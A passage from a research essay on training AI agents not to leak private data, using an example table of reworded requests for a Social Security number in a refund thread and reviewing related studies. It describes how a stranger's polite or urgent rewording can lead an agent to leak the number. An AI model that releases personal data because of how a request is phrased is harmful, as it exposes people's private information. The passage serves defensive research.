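None of these rewards depends directly on how polite or suspicious a request sounds, but wording may still predict the right answer in the training data, as it does in ordinary refusal training. Pairing each wording with both information that should be shared and information that should be withheld would directly remove that connection, as in the test proposed earlier for measuring the two effects. The table shows what such data might look like for Danny's refund thread.

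| Request | Recipient | Number in the thread? | Correct release |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Give me the Social Security number in the refund thread." | Stranger | Yes | Nothing |
| "Please send me the refund thread." | Stranger | Yes | Nothing |
| "Sorry to rush you, but could you send me the refund thread?" | Stranger | Yes | Nothing |
| "Give me the Social Security number in the refund thread." | Danny | Yes | The number |
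| "Please send me the refund thread." | Danny | Yes | The whole thread |
| "Please send me the refund thread." | Danny's bookkeeper | Yes | The thread without the number |
| "Please send me the refund thread." | Danny's bookkeeper | No | The whole thread |

The first three rows change the wording and keep the correct release the same. The four requests that read "Please send me the refund thread" all use the same wording, but the correct release depends on who receives the thread and what it contains. If each wording appeared equally often with recipients who are allowed to have the number and recipients who aren't, a model that went by wording alone would be right about whether to share the number only half the time.

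The rewordings may change a request's tone, urgency and vocabulary, but not the recipient's identity or a purpose the agent can verify, because those can legitimately change the answer.

The reward would then need a list of what each recipient may have, and a way to find those details in a message even when the agent has paraphrased or implied them. Huang and colleagues' opponent finds such details, but it reads the conversation as well as the reply, so a suspicious-sounding request could influence what it reports. A developer could give it a neutral restatement of the request in place of the conversation. Scoring each group of rewordings by its worst result would also help, because an attacker needs only one wording that works. A model that handles nine wordings perfectly and leaks on the tenth would still average 90%.

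*It Takes Two* (2026) gives a precise form to a closely related goal. Its ideal agent is as likely to write any given message when it can see the forbidden information as when it can't:

P(message | task, needed information, forbidden information) = P(message | task, needed information)

Such a message doesn't reveal what the agent withheld, or even that it withheld anything, which is also the purpose of neither confirming nor denying. The paper argues that a single reward is too coarse to teach this. Its method has the model explain why each needed detail belongs in the message and why each forbidden one doesn't. It then trains the model to match two versions of itself, one that has read the reasons for including details and one that has read the reasons for leaving them out. The training tasks come from Lan and colleagues, so the method depends on their labels. Fixing sensitivity to wording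 would also require the agent to release the same information however a request is worded.

Researchers have tried most of these pieces separately. Lan and colleagues based the reward on what the model released, using lists written for a particular recipient, but didn't build their tasks as sets of rewordings. Huang and colleagues varied the tone, structure and length of their data while keeping the meaning, which provides part of the first kind of group. Their main results average over all wordings, so they don't show whether leakage still depends on wording. Xue and colleagues used 248 harmless requests that shared the phrasing of harmful ones. These served as the second kind of group for refusals in chat, where the recipient didn't vary. Ebead and colleagues varied the recipient and the need for the information, but only to test models.

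None of these studies trained an agent on both kinds of group with a reward based on what it released and to whom. To find out whether the grouping helps, a developer could train two copies of a model on the same number of tasks with the same reward, one on crossed groups and the other on unrelated tasks. The developer would then test both on wordings, recipients and kinds of secret that neither had seen. The grouped copy should leak less when a stranger asks politely and still give Danny his own number when he asks bluntly.
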